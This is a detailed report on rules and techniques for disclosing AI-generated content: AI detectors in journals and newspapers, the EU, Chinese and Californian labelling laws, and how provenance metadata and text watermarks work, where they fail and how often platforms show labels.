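| Pangram, cancer research methods sections | 0.07% | 6 |
| Pangram, news articles (company's figure) | 0.001% | Fewer than 1 |
| Pangram, outside test | 0.08% | 6 |
| Originality.AI, *JAMA Network Open* articles | 0 to 2.2%, depending on the month | 0 to 176 |

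At the software's false-alarm rate for abstracts, at most about 26 of the 2,749 abstracts that Pangram flagged at AACR in 2024 were false alarms, so the estimate of widespread undisclosed use is sound. But that rate was measured on old text, and it may not hold now if people have begun to write more like the chatbots they read. An average rate can also hide more frequent false alarms for some authors. A 2023 study found that the detectors of that time were biased against people writing in English as a second language.

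Detectors also miss a lot of AI text. Originality.AI's software flagged only six of the 15 *JAMA Network Open* articles that disclosed AI writing help, though some of the other nine may have used too little AI to reach its threshold of 10 per cent of the text. Russell and colleagues compared Pangram with a rival, GPTZero, on 1,000 news articles. The two agreed on 98 per cent of the articles that Pangram classed as human but only 78 per cent of those it classed as AI-generated, perhaps because they treat mixed texts differently. Authors can also disguise AI text, and Staiman's company is receiving a surge of requests to remove the signs of AI from manuscripts.

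The larger difficulty is that an author whose AI use is correctly flagged may not have broken a rule. Evanko and Di Natale could not tell whether AI had written a passage, translated it or tidied its grammar. Suppose that in the first example the publisher exempts light editing, and that a quarter of the 1,800 authors whom the detector caught had done nothing more. The publisher would then wrongly accuse those 450 as well as the 80 flagged in error, or 28 per cent of everyone it accused. Even with a perfect detector, the publisher would still need a clear rule and some knowledge of how each author worked.

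In Gujarat, a college could measure the same chimney again. An editor who doubts a detector's result can only run another program that also relies on style, and an accused author can offer little beyond old drafts. Marks that a provider embeds in the text as its system writes, discussed in a later section, would give firmer evidence. *Disclosure is not documentation* notes that comparative work on editorial policies rejects detectors as the sole basis for a finding of misconduct. Staiman argues that publishers should not buy detectors at all, because they are unreliable and imply that AI help with writing is forbidden. Detectors are much more reliable for estimating how many authors use AI than Staiman allows.

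Some publishers punish AI misuse that they can prove. arXiv, the main online archive for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, now bans authors for a year if their work contains obvious AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist, as Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reports. Anyone can look up a reference, so proving that one is fake does not require an AI detector. The rule catches careless authors, but an author who checks the references can still use AI without disclosing it.

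### Newspapers

Russell and colleagues ran Pangram's detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It classed 9.1 per cent as partly or wholly AI-generated. At the higher of the two error rates they cite for the detector, 0.08 per cent, about 150 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be false alarms. The researchers read 200 flagged articles from different newspapers and found that seven disclosed AI use.

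Unlike the medical journals, most of these newspapers had no public rule to break. Of the 200, 186 had published no AI policy, 12 allowed AI and two banned it. The disclosure rate was 3.5 per cent (seven of 200), compared with 3.1 per cent at *JAMA Network Open*, which requires disclosure. The samples are small and the detectors differ, so the true gap could easily be larger. But if the journal's rule had a large effect on disclosure, it should have shown up even in samples this small.

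AI use was heaviest in small local papers and in routine subjects such as the weather. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 0.7 per cent of news articles but 4.5 per cent of opinion pieces, many of them by guest contributors, including senators and chief executives. A newspaper can set rules for its own reporters and watch how they work, but its editors, like journal editors, have to take a guest writer's word about whether they used AI.

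## How the EU, China and California divide the duty to disclose AI content

Journals put the whole duty to disclose AI use on authors, and very few complied. A law can instead place some or all of the duty on the provider (the company that develops an AI system or offers it under its own name) or on the platform that shows the result to the public. The European Union requires providers to mark what their systems produce, and professional users to label some of it. China places duties on providers, users and platforms. California's law applies to large providers first, to large platforms from 2027, and to makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028, but it requires nothing of users.

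### The EU: a mark from the provider, a label from the professional user

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains four transparency duties. Two concern people who deal with an AI system directly, such as customers talking to a chatbot, and the other two concern content.

Under the EU AI Act, providers must put a machine-readable mark in the text, images, audio and video their systems generate, so that software can recognise the content as artificial. People usually cannot see or hear this mark. Professional users of AI, whom the Act calls deployers, must visibly or audibly disclose deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. If an advertising agency generates a video of a celebrity praising a watch, the AI company's system must embed a mark in the video, and the agency must add a label that viewers will notice. The agency cannot rely on the embedded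 mark, because viewers would need software to find it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who counts as a provider and who counts as a deployer. They are not binding, and only the EU's highest court can settle the meaning of the act. A company that offers a chatbot in the EU under its own name is a provider, wherever it is based. So is a company that retrains another company's system and puts its own name on the result. In the watch example, the deployer is the agency, not its employees. The watchmaker is not a deployer either if it commissioned the advertisement and let the agency decide whether and how to use AI.

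The platform that shows the video has no duty under Article 50. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but the act does not require this. Very large platforms have a separate duty under the Digital Services Act to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation, and the marks could help them find AI content.

### What Europeans need not disclose

The EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and that a person would mistake for authentic. The Commission reads "existing" broadly, so a realistic portrait of an invented person can count, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. An AI image in an advertisement is a deepfake if it makes the product look better than it is, but a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape usually is not. Deepfakes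 in films, satire and other evidently creative works must still be disclosed, but the disclosure can be less obtrusive, for instance in the opening credits.

The exemption for text is much wider. A deployer must label AI-written text only if it publishes the text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Even then it needs no label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper whose editor reviews an AI-written article can therefore publish it without a label. A website that posts AI-written articles on EU policy after only a quick grammar check must label them.

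Only the publisher knows how carefully anyone read an article. The EU's code of practice, described below, asks publishers without established editorial procedures to write down how they organise reviews, but they need not document each review. If an authority finds an unlabelled AI-written article, it will therefore have trouble proving that nobody reviewed it.

The provider's duty to mark does not cover standard editing or changes that leave the substance of the user's material intact. Under the guidelines, a system need not mark corrected grammar or a translation, but must mark a summary or a rewrite that changes style and meaning. Computer code, outputs of a few words and some internal technical documents are also exempt. Article 50 leaves the provider to judge which edits are exempt, much as many journals have left authors to work out what "light editing" means, but the provider's software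 has to make that judgement automatically for millions of requests.

### Dates and fines

Both content duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to meet the marking duty. An image generator released in June 2026 therefore had until December to start marking its output, while one released in September had to do so from its first day.

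The extension did not cover labels, so an agency that used the June generator to make a deepfake in August had to label it. Nobody has to go back and label deepfakes made before 2 August. For text, the duty depends on the publication date, so an article that a chatbot wrote in July and a website published in September needs a label unless an exemption applies.

A provider or deployer that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, and an agency with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, while the Commission's AI Office handles providers whose systems run on their own general-purpose models.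 Anyone who believes a company has broken the rules can complain.

### The code of practice

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", but does not name a technique. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, sets out how companies can comply. Its first section is for providers and its second for deployers, and companies can sign either or both.

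Signing the code is voluntary and does not prove that a company complies, but it makes compliance easier to demonstrate. According to Reed Smith, a law firm, the Commission concluded on 8 July that the code was adequate for this purpose, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. Authorities will now check signatories mainly against the code, and may treat a company's adherence as a reason to reduce a fine. Companies that have not signed must show that their own methods are good enough and can expect more questions.

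Providers who sign must normally mark images, audio, video and formatted documents in two ways. They attach metadata to the file recording that AI made or altered the content, digitally signed so that software can detect tampering. They also embed an imperceptible watermark in the content, which is harder to remove than metadata. Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Texts shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) need no mark.

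Signatories must also forbid their customers to remove the metadata, and may not offer tools designed to remove marks. They may log their systems' output as an extra safeguard, but under the code a log cannot replace a mark.

An employer's Form W-2 names the worker to the tax authority, but a provider's mark shows only that AI made the content. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should not process information about the content's creator in order to mark it, since data protection law also applies. A journal that found a watermark in a manuscript would learn that an AI system had produced some of the text, but not who had asked for it.

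Signatories must offer free tools that detect their marks. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but authorities, news organisations, fact-checkers and researchers always get free access. Providers may restrict tools for plain text to verified experts of this kind, because text watermarks are less reliable and could mislead the public. An ordinary reader may therefore be unable to check whether a chatbot wrote a news article.

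Someone who finds a suspicious image also does not know which company's detector to try. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together to some degree, for example through a shared service or a readable signal in the content that identifies the right detector.

Until there are recognised benchmarks, providers test their marks by their own methods and keep the results for the authorities. This is self-reporting, and the providers have an interest in passing. But outsiders can use the detection tools too, so a researcher can generate a thousand images, crop and compress them, and count how many the tool still recognises. Outsiders can check a nutrition label in much the same way.

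The deployers' section mostly covers what a label should look like. The label must show the letters "AI", and the Commission offers a free icon for this. Tests in several EU countries found the icon was clearer with a word such as "modified" beside it. Viewers must be able to recognise the label without clicking or scanning anything, which rules out the kind of QR code that American food makers used. A deepfake video should show the label at the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals, so people who join late also see it. An audio deepfake normally opens with a short spoken notice.

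### Who has signed

The European Commission listed 266 signatories on 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 had signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers' section, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed as providers, and their systems probably produce a large share of the AI content that Europeans see. The image generator Midjourney and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were not on the list, though Article 50 also binds them if they offer their systems in the EU.

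The second list is less informative about its group. It includes Lufthansa, Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania, but many of the others are small agencies, consultancies and websites. The EU must have many times more than 219 organisations that use AI professionally, and those that volunteer to follow labelling rules are probably not the ones most likely to break them.

Text marking had drawn the most criticism by the summer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced its future Claude models would watermark their text, and said the watermark would have no practical effect on quality and could not be traced to a person or a chat. Critics objected that a watermark must make the writing worse because it slightly influences which words the model chooses. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very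 short texts, which is why the code exempts them. If this is right, the loss of quality is small, but the exemption for texts under 200 tokens leaves out many social media posts, product reviews and comments.

### China: three parties and a check by the platform

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, almost a year before Article 50. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with three other government bodies. Rules on "deep synthesis" had required labels since January 2023, but the new measures define each party's duties in much more detail, and a mandatory national standard specifies the labels' format.

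China requires providers to add two kinds of label to AI-generated content. People can see or hear the explicit label, such as a line of text on an image or a spoken notice in an audio clip. It is required for services that could confuse the public, including those that imitate human writing, clone voices or alter faces. If users can download the result, the file must carry the explicit label too. The implicit label is metadata in the file that identifies the content as AI-generated, gives the provider's name or code, and assigns the content a number. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them.

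In China, a provider can give a user who asks a copy of AI-generated content without the visible label, after making clear that the user is now responsible for labelling it. The provider must keep a record of who received the copy for at least six months. This is closer to an employer's wage report than anything in the European rules, because a second party keeps a record that links the unlabelled content to a person. But the provider does not routinely send the record to the authorities, who would have to ask for it.

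China's labelling measures require anyone who posts AI-generated content online to declare it, using a function the platform provides. They also forbid people to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide labels, or to give others tools for doing so.

The platform must then check the content's metadata. If it shows that AI made the content, the platform must put a clear notice beside it. If there is no such metadata but the user has declared the content AI-generated, the platform must add a notice that AI may have generated it. If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI output. WeChat, Douyin and Weibo introduced labelling functions around the time the measures took effect.

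The third case demands the most of the platform, because the provider's label has disappeared and the user has not disclosed anything. In the EU, a person who strips the metadata and says nothing may face no further check, while in China that person still has to get past the platform's detector. Detectors make mistakes, so platforms will flag some genuine photographs as suspected AI content and miss some fakes. The measures set no minimum accuracy for the detector.

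They also set no fines of their own but refer the authorities to existing laws and regulations, so the penalty depends on which of those a company or person has broken.

### California: large providers first, then platforms and cameras

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) dates from September 2024 and was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. A second law, AB 853, signed in October 2025, added duties for other businesses and moved the start to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply.

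California's first duties fall on providers whose generative AI systems are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users or visitors. Such a provider must embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that its system creates or alters. As far as is technically feasible and reasonable, the disclosure must include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. The provider must also let users add a visible label, and give the public a free tool for checking whether its system made a particular image, video or recording.

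The act does not cover text, so Californian law does not require a mark on an AI-written news article or research paper, though a provider that watermarks text for Europe might do so everywhere. The act also lets Californian users decline the visible label for any purpose, including advertising and politics, although other laws may apply.

From 1 January 2027, AB 853 requires large online platforms to check content for provenance data, which records where the content came from and how it was made or altered. The duty covers social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They must tell users when reliable provenance data is available, let them inspect it, and not knowingly remove it. They need only look for data that follows widely adopted technical standards. Unlike Chinese platforms, they do not have to look for other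 traces of AI, so content without provenance data will appear without a notice.

From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices must build a hidden disclosure feature into new models sold in California. By default, a photograph will record the device that took it and when, as far as technically feasible. Like a "non-GMO" label on food, this helps people with genuine content prove that it is genuine. If enough photographs carry such a record, viewers may start to doubt those that do not. For years, though, many genuine photographs will also lack one because they come from older cameras or privacy-conscious photographers, which will make fakes harder to spot.

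Providers, large platforms and device makers that break the law face a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation for each day it continues, or $1,825,000 for a violation that lasts a year. The state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue. The act exempts services that offer only video games, television, films or similar entertainment that their users did not make.

| | EU | China | California |
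|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Machine-readable mark on text, images, audio and video, with a means of detecting it | Visible or audible label where the public could be confused; label in the metadata | If it has over 1 million monthly users: hidden disclosure in images, audio and video; optional visible label; free detection tool |
| User | Professionals label deepfakes and unreviewed text on matters of public interest | Anyone who posts AI content declares it | No duty |
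| Platform | No duty under the AI Act | Checks for labels and traces of AI, and adds a notice | Large platforms show provenance data and do not strip it |
| Start | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marks from older systems | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026; platforms in 2027, recording devices in 2028 |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) | Depends on other laws | $5,000 per violation per day |

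### Personal use

Suppose someone uses a popular AI service to make a realistic video of a flood in their own city and posts it on social media as a joke. The EU, China and California all require the provider to mark the video, but they differ in what they require of the person who posts it.

In the EU, a private individual who makes a deepfake video has no duty to label it, because the AI Act exempts individuals from the deployer's duties in "purely personal, non-professional activity". The Commission's guidelines include deepfakes that private individuals spread on social media as an example. The exemption ends when the person regularly earns money from the activity, so an influencer paid for such videos would have to label them. In China, the person must declare the video only if they post it, whether or not they earn anything from it. In California, neither a private individual nor a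 professional has to label it.

The European exemption spares private people a duty that authorities could hardly enforce, but a private person's video of the flood may frighten as many people as a professional's. The embedded mark warns viewers only if they check it or the platform chooses to display it. Platforms may have a reason not to display it. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whose comments Uuk summarises, points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it.

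### Open-weight models

The person could instead make the video with an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone can run and alter it. They could run it at home, where no company would see the request or handle the output, and switch off any code that adds a mark.

The AI Act requires the provider of a complete AI system to mark its output, even if the system is open source. But under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that publishes only a model under a free and open-source licence has no marking duty, though the Commission encourages it to build marks into the model. A company that turns the model into an app becomes the provider and must mark what the app produces. If a private individual runs the model at home, probably nobody has an enforceable duty to mark or label the resulting video.

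Developers who have the duty and sign the code still have lighter obligations if they release their systems openly. Other signatories must prohibit users from removing metadata marks, while open-source developers only have to advise against it in their documentation. A licence that banned removal would conflict with the freedom to modify that defines open-source software, and the developer could hardly detect a breach.

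China's measures contain no exemption for open models, but their labelling duty applies only to companies that provide a service. A video made by someone running a model at home may therefore have no label when it reaches a platform. The other two safeguards still apply. The person posting the video must declare that it is AI-generated, and the platform must look for traces of AI. However, the declaration relies on that person's honesty, and the platform's check relies on imperfect detection software.

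California tries to act before a model is downloaded. Under SB 942, a large provider that licenses its system must require licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to add the hidden disclosure. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. That may work with a business customer, but revoking a licence does not delete a model already downloaded to thousands of private computers.

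Starting in 2027, AB 853 therefore bars websites from knowingly offering AI systems for download that do not add the disclosures required by the act. This could keep such systems off the main download sites, but it does not cover copies already downloaded, and people can alter a compliant model after downloading it. Because the rule applies only to knowing violations, sites have little reason to test the models they host. It is unclear whether the rule extends to systems from developers with fewer than a million users, who have no duty to add the disclosures.

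### Enforcement so far

China has the longest enforcement record. In April 2025, before its labelling measures took effect, the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against the misuse of AI that included missing labels. In June it reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content and acted against about 3,700 accounts. These totals cover every kind of misuse, so they do not show how many cases involved labels. The regulator has since announced action against apps that lacked the required labels and accounts that posted AI content without one. These announcements show that the regulator is active, but not how much AI content still circulates unlabelled.

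No fine under Article 50 or penalty under California's act appears to have become public by early December 2026. Both laws had applied for only four months by then, and the EU's marking duty had covered older systems for only a few days. The first European cases may well concern missing marks, since an authority can generate an image itself and check it with the provider's detection tool. Missing labels are harder to prove, because the authority must first establish that AI made the content, and a deployer that hides its use of AI may also have removed the mark.

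## How marks made by the provider work and where they are lost

The EU, China and California all ask the provider to mark AI content, because its system handles every output before anyone else sees it. A provider can attach a signed record to a file, hide a signal in the content, or keep a copy of each output to compare with suspicious content later.

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound, such as the date on a phone photograph. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so a note there that AI made an image proves little. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group of camera makers, news organisations and technology companies, maintains an open standard for signed metadata records, known to the public as Content Credentials.

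When a generator makes an image, its software writes a short record and computes a code from the record and the image, so that a change to either would change the code. It then signs the code with the provider's secret key. Other software can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the record or moved it to another picture. In an example from OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, a successful check returns the company's legal name, the model that made the image and the time to the second, but nothing that names the user.

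The signature protects the record from forgery, but a program that opens the image and saves a new copy may leave the record out. The copy then looks like any other file without Content Credentials. Some files never get a record. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models attach Content Credentials when they create a file, so a cloud service that offers Claude without the file features adds none. Claude's text watermark is part of how the model writes, so it reaches customers of every service that offers Claude.

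### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. In an image, it consists of tiny pixel changes that a detector can recognise but a viewer doesn't notice. A fairly small image of 512 by 512 has 262,144 pixels, which leaves plenty of room for a signal. A chatbot's reply consists only of words, so the provider has to put the signal in the choice of words.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one at random. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the sentence "The weather today was cold and…" could continue with "overcast" or "grey", and readers will rarely care which. A watermark uses thousands of such choices.

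The simplest method to follow is one that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023:

1. Before each token, the software combines a secret key with the text so far to pick a share γ of the vocabulary as favoured tokens. The selection changes at every step, so "grey" may be a favoured token in one sentence and not in the next.
2. The software slightly raises the model's scores for the favoured tokens. The model still chooses among sensible words but picks favoured ones more often than it otherwise would.
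3. To check a text, a detector with the same key works out which tokens were favoured at each step and counts how many of them the text contains.
4. The detector compares this count with the number to expect in a text written without the key.

Someone who doesn't have the key will hit favoured tokens only by accident. In a text of T tokens, the expected number is γT, and the usual spread around it (the standard deviation) is √(Tγ(1−γ)). If the detector counts g favoured tokens, the evidence for a watermark is

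z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)).

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) uses this formula. A detector based on the formula flags any text whose z is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, the software favours half of the vocabulary, and the detector counts 130 favoured tokens. Without the watermark, the expected count is 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. The count is 30 above that, so z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. About one in 75,000 unmarked texts would score this high by chance. If the provider accepted false alarms on 1 per cent of unmarked texts, 117 favoured tokens would be enough to flag a text.

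The mark is harder to detect in short texts. If 65 per cent of the tokens are favoured, as in this example, z equals 0.3 × √T, so quadrupling the number of tokens only doubles the score. A 20-token text with 13 favoured tokens scores only 1.3, which is unremarkable. The text needs about 60 tokens to reach the 1 per cent threshold.

The watermark is hard to detect in predictable text, such as computer code and short factual answers, because it works only where the model has a choice of words. After "2 + 2 =" the model has to write "4", whether or not the key favours it. Suppose the subject fixes 100 of the 200 tokens. About 50 of those will be favoured by chance, and if the model picks favoured tokens 65 per cent of the time for the rest, the total is 115. z then falls to 2.1, which is below the 1 per cent threshold even though the watermark was on throughout.

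The formula treats each token as an independent coin toss, but tokens in real text are not independent. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that detectors using z raise more false alarms than the formula predicts.

### The watermarks that companies use

Google has used SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024, and Anthropic adopted a version of it for Claude in August 2026. At each step, the software draws several candidates for the next token from the model's probabilities. It uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to assign each candidate a number, then picks one through a knockout tournament in which the higher number wins. The detector recomputes the numbers and checks whether their average is suspiciously high. In the setting that companies report using, the watermark changes only the source of the randomness, so any single reply, taken alone, is as likely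 as it would be without the watermark.

OpenAI first offered its own method, textGrain, to developers who opted in, and in October 2026 began applying it to text for users in the EU. OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026).

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the complaint that watermarks make writing worse. They used the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two freely downloadable models, Gemma and Llama. For 500 questions, they compared a watermarked answer with an unmarked one, and two unmarked answers that differed only by chance. The watermark changed the prose no more than chance did, and an AI judge that wasn't told which answer was watermarked preferred neither.

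The models also solved 364 programming problems, ten times each. Gemma's programs passed their tests equally often with and without the watermark. Llama's passed 60.7 per cent of the time with it and 63.8 per cent without, a small but real loss. Between 25 and 31 per cent of the programs were exactly the same with and without the watermark, which shows how little room the problems left for it to change the code.

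### How many marked texts detectors miss

Nemecek and colleagues then set their detector to a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and ran it on the watermarked answers. It caught 39 per cent of 200-token passages and 56 to 59 per cent of 400-token passages. It did barely better than guessing on code.

OpenAI reports better results for textGrain. It catches about 80 per cent of 200-token passages at the same target, but detection drops to 17 per cent after 25 per cent of the words are changed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

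Detection works much better on much longer passages. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, detected 97.8 per cent of SynthID-Text passages of 1,000 tokens with a simple detector like the one Nemecek and colleagues used, and 99.9 per cent of textGrain passages with a detector they rebuilt from OpenAI's technical report. They used different models from Nemecek and colleagues, so length may not explain the whole difference, but the formula predicts that it has a large effect.

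A thousand tokens is roughly 750 words, so detectors should do well on an unedited essay or news article and badly on product reviews and social media posts, where a flood of AI text is perhaps most worrying. Much of the text just above the 200-token limit in the EU's code of practice will probably carry a mark that nobody can detect reliably.

### False alarms

A watermark's main advantage over software that judges writing style is supposed to be a known rate of false alarms. Dao and colleagues tested whether the advertised rate holds and found two reasons it may not.

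A provider picks one secret key and uses it on everything, while the usual guarantee on false positives is an average over all the keys it might have picked. If nine keys in ten never flagged human writing and the tenth flagged 10 per cent of it, the average would be 1 per cent, but a provider that picked the tenth key would wrongly flag one human text in ten. A key can flag too much human writing because it favours common word sequences, which people use anyway.

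To see how often this happens, the researchers drew 1,000 keys and ran each on up to 10,000 unmarked texts from each of 12 collections. For textGrain, the average false-positive rate stayed close to the 1 per cent target, but in the worst collection 4.5 per cent of the keys had a rate above 1.5 per cent, and a few had more than double the target. The problem is modest, and a provider could avoid it by testing its key on a wide range of text before using it.

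SynthID's more powerful detector has a larger problem. No formula predicts its scores on unmarked text, so someone has to run it on a sample of human writing and set the threshold where it flags 1 per cent. The researchers did this with 10,000 passages from the web. The threshold worked on other passages from the same collection, but on Python code the detector exceeded the 1 per cent target with all 1,000 keys, and on average it flagged more than a third of the unmarked code. It met the target on about half of the text collections and exceeded it on the rest. It also did worse when the researchers set the threshold on one year's web pages and tested it on later ones.

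Google and Anthropic have not published how they set their thresholds, and Dao and colleagues could not confirm that either company uses this detector. A company could set a separate threshold for code or decline to judge code. Google's released detector can also return "uncertain". The result shows how much the error rate depends on decisions that only the provider knows.

A stricter threshold fixes the problem for methods whose expected scores can be calculated with a formula. Dao and colleagues show that a provider that wants a 1 per cent false-positive rate should flag a text only if an unmarked one would score as high less than once in 40,000 times. With that rule, none of the keys they tested exceeded 1.5 per cent. On 1,000-token passages, textGrain's detection rate stayed at 99.9 per cent, while the simple SynthID detector's fell from 97.8 to 93.4 per cent. Detection rates fall further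 on short passages. The text with 130 favoured tokens out of 200 would still be flagged, but one with 120 would not.

The journal editors discussed earlier had only style detectors to go on. Pangram's software wrongly flagged 0.22 per cent of old cancer abstracts, so a watermark detector set to a 1 per cent false-positive rate would wrongly flag text more often. Watermarks are stronger evidence than style detectors' results when the passage is long and the provider has set a strict threshold. A research paper is long enough if the author has kept most of the chatbot's wording.

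### What a detected mark proves

A detected watermark shows that a model probably chose many of the words, but not whether the model wrote the text or heavily edited it. Anthropic says that if Claude corrects only the grammar of a human text, there may be too few changes to detect, but that a translation by Claude carries the full mark because Claude chose every word. A detector would therefore give the same result for a paper that a researcher wrote in Portuguese and had Claude translate as for one that Claude invented.

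A missing mark proves even less, because Claude's detector tests only for Claude's mark. The text may come from a person, from another company's model with a different key, or from an older model.

Outsiders also have to trust the provider on much of this. Nemecek and colleagues could test the published method but not the systems in use, because no company has released matching replies from its own model with and without the watermark. Google compared watermarked and ordinary replies in nearly 20 million live Gemini conversations and found no difference in users' ratings, but it published only the totals. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's assurance that its watermark is untraceable either. The published method stores nothing about the user, but a company could give each customer a different key and then identify the customer by finding which key matched. Nobody could tell this from the text.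 Nemecek and colleagues propose that accredited auditors examine how companies manage their keys. Gujarat's experience suggests it would matter who chose and paid those auditors.

### Records of output

A provider can also leave the content unchanged and store a copy of each output, or a fingerprint of it, a short code that stays similar when the content changes slightly. To check a suspicious text or image, the provider searches its archive for a close match. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) treats this retrieval-based approach as separate from watermarking. Adobe's *The AI Watermark Paradox* points out that the AI Act leaves room for logs and fingerprints, though the code of practice accepts logs only alongside marks.

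A watermark depends on free choice of words, so it barely marks code and short answers. An archive of outputs can hold these texts, but it produces false alarms on them because they are the texts people are most likely to write independently. If Claude and a student both write the obvious five-line program for sorting a list, the match does not show that the student copied it.

False alarms also become more common as the archive grows. Suppose a provider stores a year's output of 365 billion replies, and an unrelated text has a one in a trillion chance of matching any given reply. The chance that it matches at least one is about 31 per cent. To avoid this, the provider would have to require much closer matches, and would then miss edited copies.

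The greater difficulty is privacy. Unlike a watermark, which needs one key, an archive must keep something from every conversation, including medical and legal ones that users may expect the company to delete. An archive linked to accounts could also show who received a text, so many users would object to it, and courts or governments might demand access. Storing fingerprints reveals less than storing full copies, but a provider that links them to account names can still confirm that a particular person received a particular text. Outsiders would depend on the provider for every answer, because only the provider can search the archive.

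### From the generator to the viewer

Suppose someone makes a realistic picture of a flooded street and posts it on social media. For viewers to see a label, the generator has to mark the picture, the mark has to survive the upload, and the platform has to read it and show a notice.

Many generators have not marked their images at all. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 19 (38 per cent) and adequate labelling of deepfakes in four (8 per cent). At the time, China's earlier rules were the only ones described in the previous section that required such marks. Larger companies have since done more. OpenAI has put Content Credentials on images since 2024 and added Google's SynthID watermark in May 2026, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*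 (2026). It uses both because metadata such as Content Credentials can carry more detail than a watermark. Open-weight models still need not apply any mark, although researchers have built watermarks into their parameters, which makes the marks harder to switch off.

Metadata often disappears when a picture is uploaded. Platforms usually make their own copy in a different size or format, and the copy may not include the metadata. A screenshot is also a new file, so it may lack the metadata too. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that the social network X removes metadata from uploads, and none of the images checked there still had C2PA metadata. The SynthID watermark did survive uploading, and OpenAI's tool found it in 36 of the AI-generated images and in none of the others. Most of the AI-generated images had no watermark,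 as the researchers expected, because OpenAI was still introducing it.

Even if the mark survives, the platform has to look for it in the right place. Meta's AI tool marks its images as AI-made in a metadata field defined by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, while OpenAI and Google use C2PA metadata. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some Meta images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, apparently because those platforms do not read the IPTC field.

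A platform may also read the mark without showing it to users. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps to lead work on the C2PA standard, told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that many platforms do this and use the data internally. Indicator's audits measure the labels that users see. In the autumn of 2025 it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169, or about a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55 per cent. TikTok labelled videos from its own tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

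Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved. Whether a post got a label depended on the tool that made it, the platform and the device Indicator used to upload it.

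Both audits used content from large companies that had promised to mark it, and nobody tried to hide its origin. Content from a deceptive user would probably be labeled even less often. The audits also predate the EU's marking duty and California's duty on platforms, so they measure what companies did voluntarily, and a new audit may well find more labels.

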